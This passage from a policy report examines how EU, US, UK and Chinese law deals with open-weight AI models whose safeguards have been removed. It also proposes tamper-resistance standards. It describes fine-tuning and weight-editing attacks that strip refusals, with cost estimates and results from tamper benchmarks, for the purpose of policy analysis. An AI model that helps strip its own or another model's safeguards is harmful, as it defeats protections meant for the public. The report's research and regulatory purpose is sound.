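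Most uploaders probably don't go to this trouble, so tracing can still be useful. If researchers find a fault in a popular model, a host could find the models derived from it and warn their users. It could also spot a removed model that someone has re-uploaded under another name. Tracing doesn't show who made the change or whether the safeguards still work. It also requires access to the weights, which an investigator may not have if the model runs behind someone else's service.

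| Measure | What it can achieve | Once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| Content policy | Sets out what uploaders may share | Applies only on that host's site |
| Removal | Stops new downloads from the site | Leaves every saved copy working |
| Gating | Deters casual users and creates a record | Does not bind anyone who gets the file elsewhere |
| Ancestry tracing | Finds related models and disguised re-uploads | Works on any copy that an investigator can inspect |

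### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The category includes large language models and can include image generators.

Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model, under a free and open-source licence. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify.

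The exemption does not cover the most capable models if they pose a risk of large-scale harm, known as systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must test them, including with adversarial methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

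Some capable open models may fall below the line. If the chips that pretrained the larger gpt-oss model averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of their peak speed, its 2.1 million processor hours come to

2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold. The official calculation can include other computing, such as generating training data, so this is only a rough guide. Still, OpenAI considered the model capable enough to need worst-case tests in biology and hacking.

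Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, also published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and does not forbid open release. Signatories agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they plan to release the model. One option is to widen access in stages and hold back the weights at first.

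This is the closest that EU rules come to requiring tamper resistance. A signatory that plans to publish weights would struggle to argue that refusal training alone is robust enough. It could instead argue that the model isn't dangerous without the training, or that other measures keep the risk acceptable. Meta, which developed Llama, declined to sign the code in 2025.

### Would removing a safeguard make someone a provider?

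A person who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest a test based on computing:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

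Removing a safeguard would take far less than a third of the computing used for pretraining. For gpt-oss, a third is 700,000 processor hours, which would cost $1.4 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.2% as much computing as pretraining and would have needed about 150 times as much to reach a third. Methods that edit the weights without training use almost no computing.

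The Commission chose a high threshold because, if every modification counted, a clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own notes might have to document it like an AI company, and so might thousands of hobbyists. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. An expensive project to teach a model Estonian could exceed the threshold, while an afternoon's work that removes every refusal would not.

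Under another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, liability for a modified product depends partly on the effect of the change. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it takes on the manufacturer's liability for defects. A company that strips the safeguards from a model and sells a chatbot built on it could therefore have to compensate people the chatbot injures. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so an amateur who posts the same model for free would probably not be liable under it.

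### The United States

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and prepare to act if they appeared. The open models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the agency's judgment about their risks is weak evidence about the risks of current models.

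In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that other people had fine-tuned. Responsibility would have passed to whoever did the fine-tuning only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

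California instead adopted SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law covers open models above the threshold but doesn't require developers to make their safeguards tamper-resistant. Someone who removes a safeguard with a few hours of training does not become a frontier developer by doing so. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

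Congress has paid more attention to where open models come from. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they found that American companies already use these models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the models may behave in ways ordinary evaluations miss.

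Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment and warn that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

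These proposals only partly address the problem of modified models. A rule based on national origin would not affect an American model whose refusals had been removed. It would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese model that an American company had fine-tuned and renamed, unless officials could trace the model's origin. The chairmen's recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running" depend on that kind of information about origin.

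### British law on tools for making abuse imagery

Britain has taken a narrower approach. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence should cover a small LoRA file as well as a complete model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

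The offence depends on what someone adapted the tool to do, not how much computing they used, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the original developer's safeguard failed. The government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the measure will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for the prohibited purpose. The Act separately makes it an offence to make or supply tools for generating fake intimate images, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Childrens Wellbeing and Schools Act*.

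A host does not commit the section 72 offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and promptly removed it on finding out. This protects a site that hosts far more models than its staff could inspect, but gives the site little reason to look for illegal ones. Directors and managers can also be guilty if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29, 2026, but its official text marks section 72 as prospective, meaning nobody has yet set a date for it to take effect. The United States had no federal statute explicitly criminalising these generators when IWF reviewed the law in March 2026, although prosecutors could charge people who used one to produce abuse imagery. EU legislators were still negotiating a directive that would ban models designed or fine-tuned for this purpose.

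### China's focus on public services

China mainly regulates AI when a company offers it to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make service providers responsible for the content their services produce, and exclude research and development that does not serve the public in mainland China. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A company that fine-tunes an open model and launches a chatbot in China therefore takes on these duties itself, however little it spent on the modification.

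This gives the authorities a way to act against a Chinese chatbot that has lost its safeguards. It does much less about a file that someone downloads in another country or runs privately on their own machine. The framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI goes further on release decisions, but it is voluntary.

### Who should bear responsibility?

Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many parties in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who should be held responsible for a harm. Each party controls something different.

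| Party | What it controls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, safety edits, tests and the decision to publish | Cannot see or stop later changes |
| Modifier | What the change does, and whether anyone tests the result | May be anonymous, abroad or unaware of the damage |
| Host | How easily strangers can find and download the model | Cannot tell an uploader's purpose from the weights |
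| User | Whether to commit the harmful act | Hard to trace on a private machine |

The case for holding users responsible is the simplest, since they choose to commit the crime. But punishment comes after the harm, and some harms, such as an epidemic, are too large for any user to compensate for. A modifier who deliberately removes safeguards and advertises the result for crime is also an obvious person to hold responsible. It would be reasonable to expect a clinic that modifies a model to test it before patients use it, but not to treat a clinic that accidentally weakens the model's refusals like someone who sells hacking tools.

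Only original developers can act before the first copy leaves their control. They also can't plausibly claim that tampering is unforeseeable, because OpenAI and others have published warnings about it. But a developer can't control what strangers do, and courts are often reluctant to blame one party for another's deliberate crime. Full liability for every modified copy would probably lead companies to stop publishing weights, even for models that pose little danger.

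A workable division of responsibility would base each party's duties on what it knew and could control. Developers would be responsible for careless testing, misleading claims about safeguards and the decision to publish a model that was dangerous without those safeguards. Modifiers would be responsible for changes they knew or should have known were harmful, and hosts for keeping a dangerous model available after learning about it. No law described here assigns all of these duties.

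### What could a duty of tamper resistance require?

The strictest law would require a safeguard that nobody can remove. The IWF wants laws that compel companies to build AI systems that people cannot use to produce abuse imagery, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). A company that hosts its own image generator could at least try to comply by checking every request. For open weights, no known method could meet the requirement, because someone with enough suitable data can train the ability back in. The law would in effect ban releasing the weights of capable image generators. Legislators might decide that such a ban is justified, but better safety edits are unlikely to make it unnecessary.

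A second version would turn the earlier definition of survival into a legal standard, with a limit h on the harm score H of the released model M after any modification T:

H(T(M)) ≤ h for every T within budget b that leaves the model useful

TamperBench's results show how hard it would be to choose the limit h. A limit of 0.5 would have excluded all 21 models, while 0.95 would have let them all through and so given no protection. A requirement to withstand only a small attack budget would be easier to meet, but an attacker could exceed that budget.

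The standard would also need to stop developers from passing by making the released model much less capable, as TAR did, or by blocking harmless fine-tuning, as SpecDef does. A regulator would therefore need two further conditions:

U(M) ≥ u, and U(F(M)) ≥ v for ordinary harmless fine-tuning F

where U is a score for usefulness, and u and v are its minimum levels before and after adaptation. No method tested so far has met all three conditions against a determined attacker.

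Legislators could instead require reasonable care, judged by the best methods available. For a new language model, that might mean filtering dangerous biology out of the training data as well as adding refusal training. A company that wanted to remove a celebrity from its image model might have to use an edit like UCE, which survived harmless fine-tuning, rather than one like ESD, which did not. The duty could grow stricter as methods improve. Courts would have to decide how much usefulness a developer must give up for a small gain in resistance.

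The most practical duties are testing and disclosure. Legislators could require developers to run fine-tuning tests before release and publish the general results on the model card. Regulators could set a separate standard for accidental damage to safety edits, which some edits can already withstand. These measures would not stop an attacker, but they would give regulators evidence about what the model can do without its safeguards.
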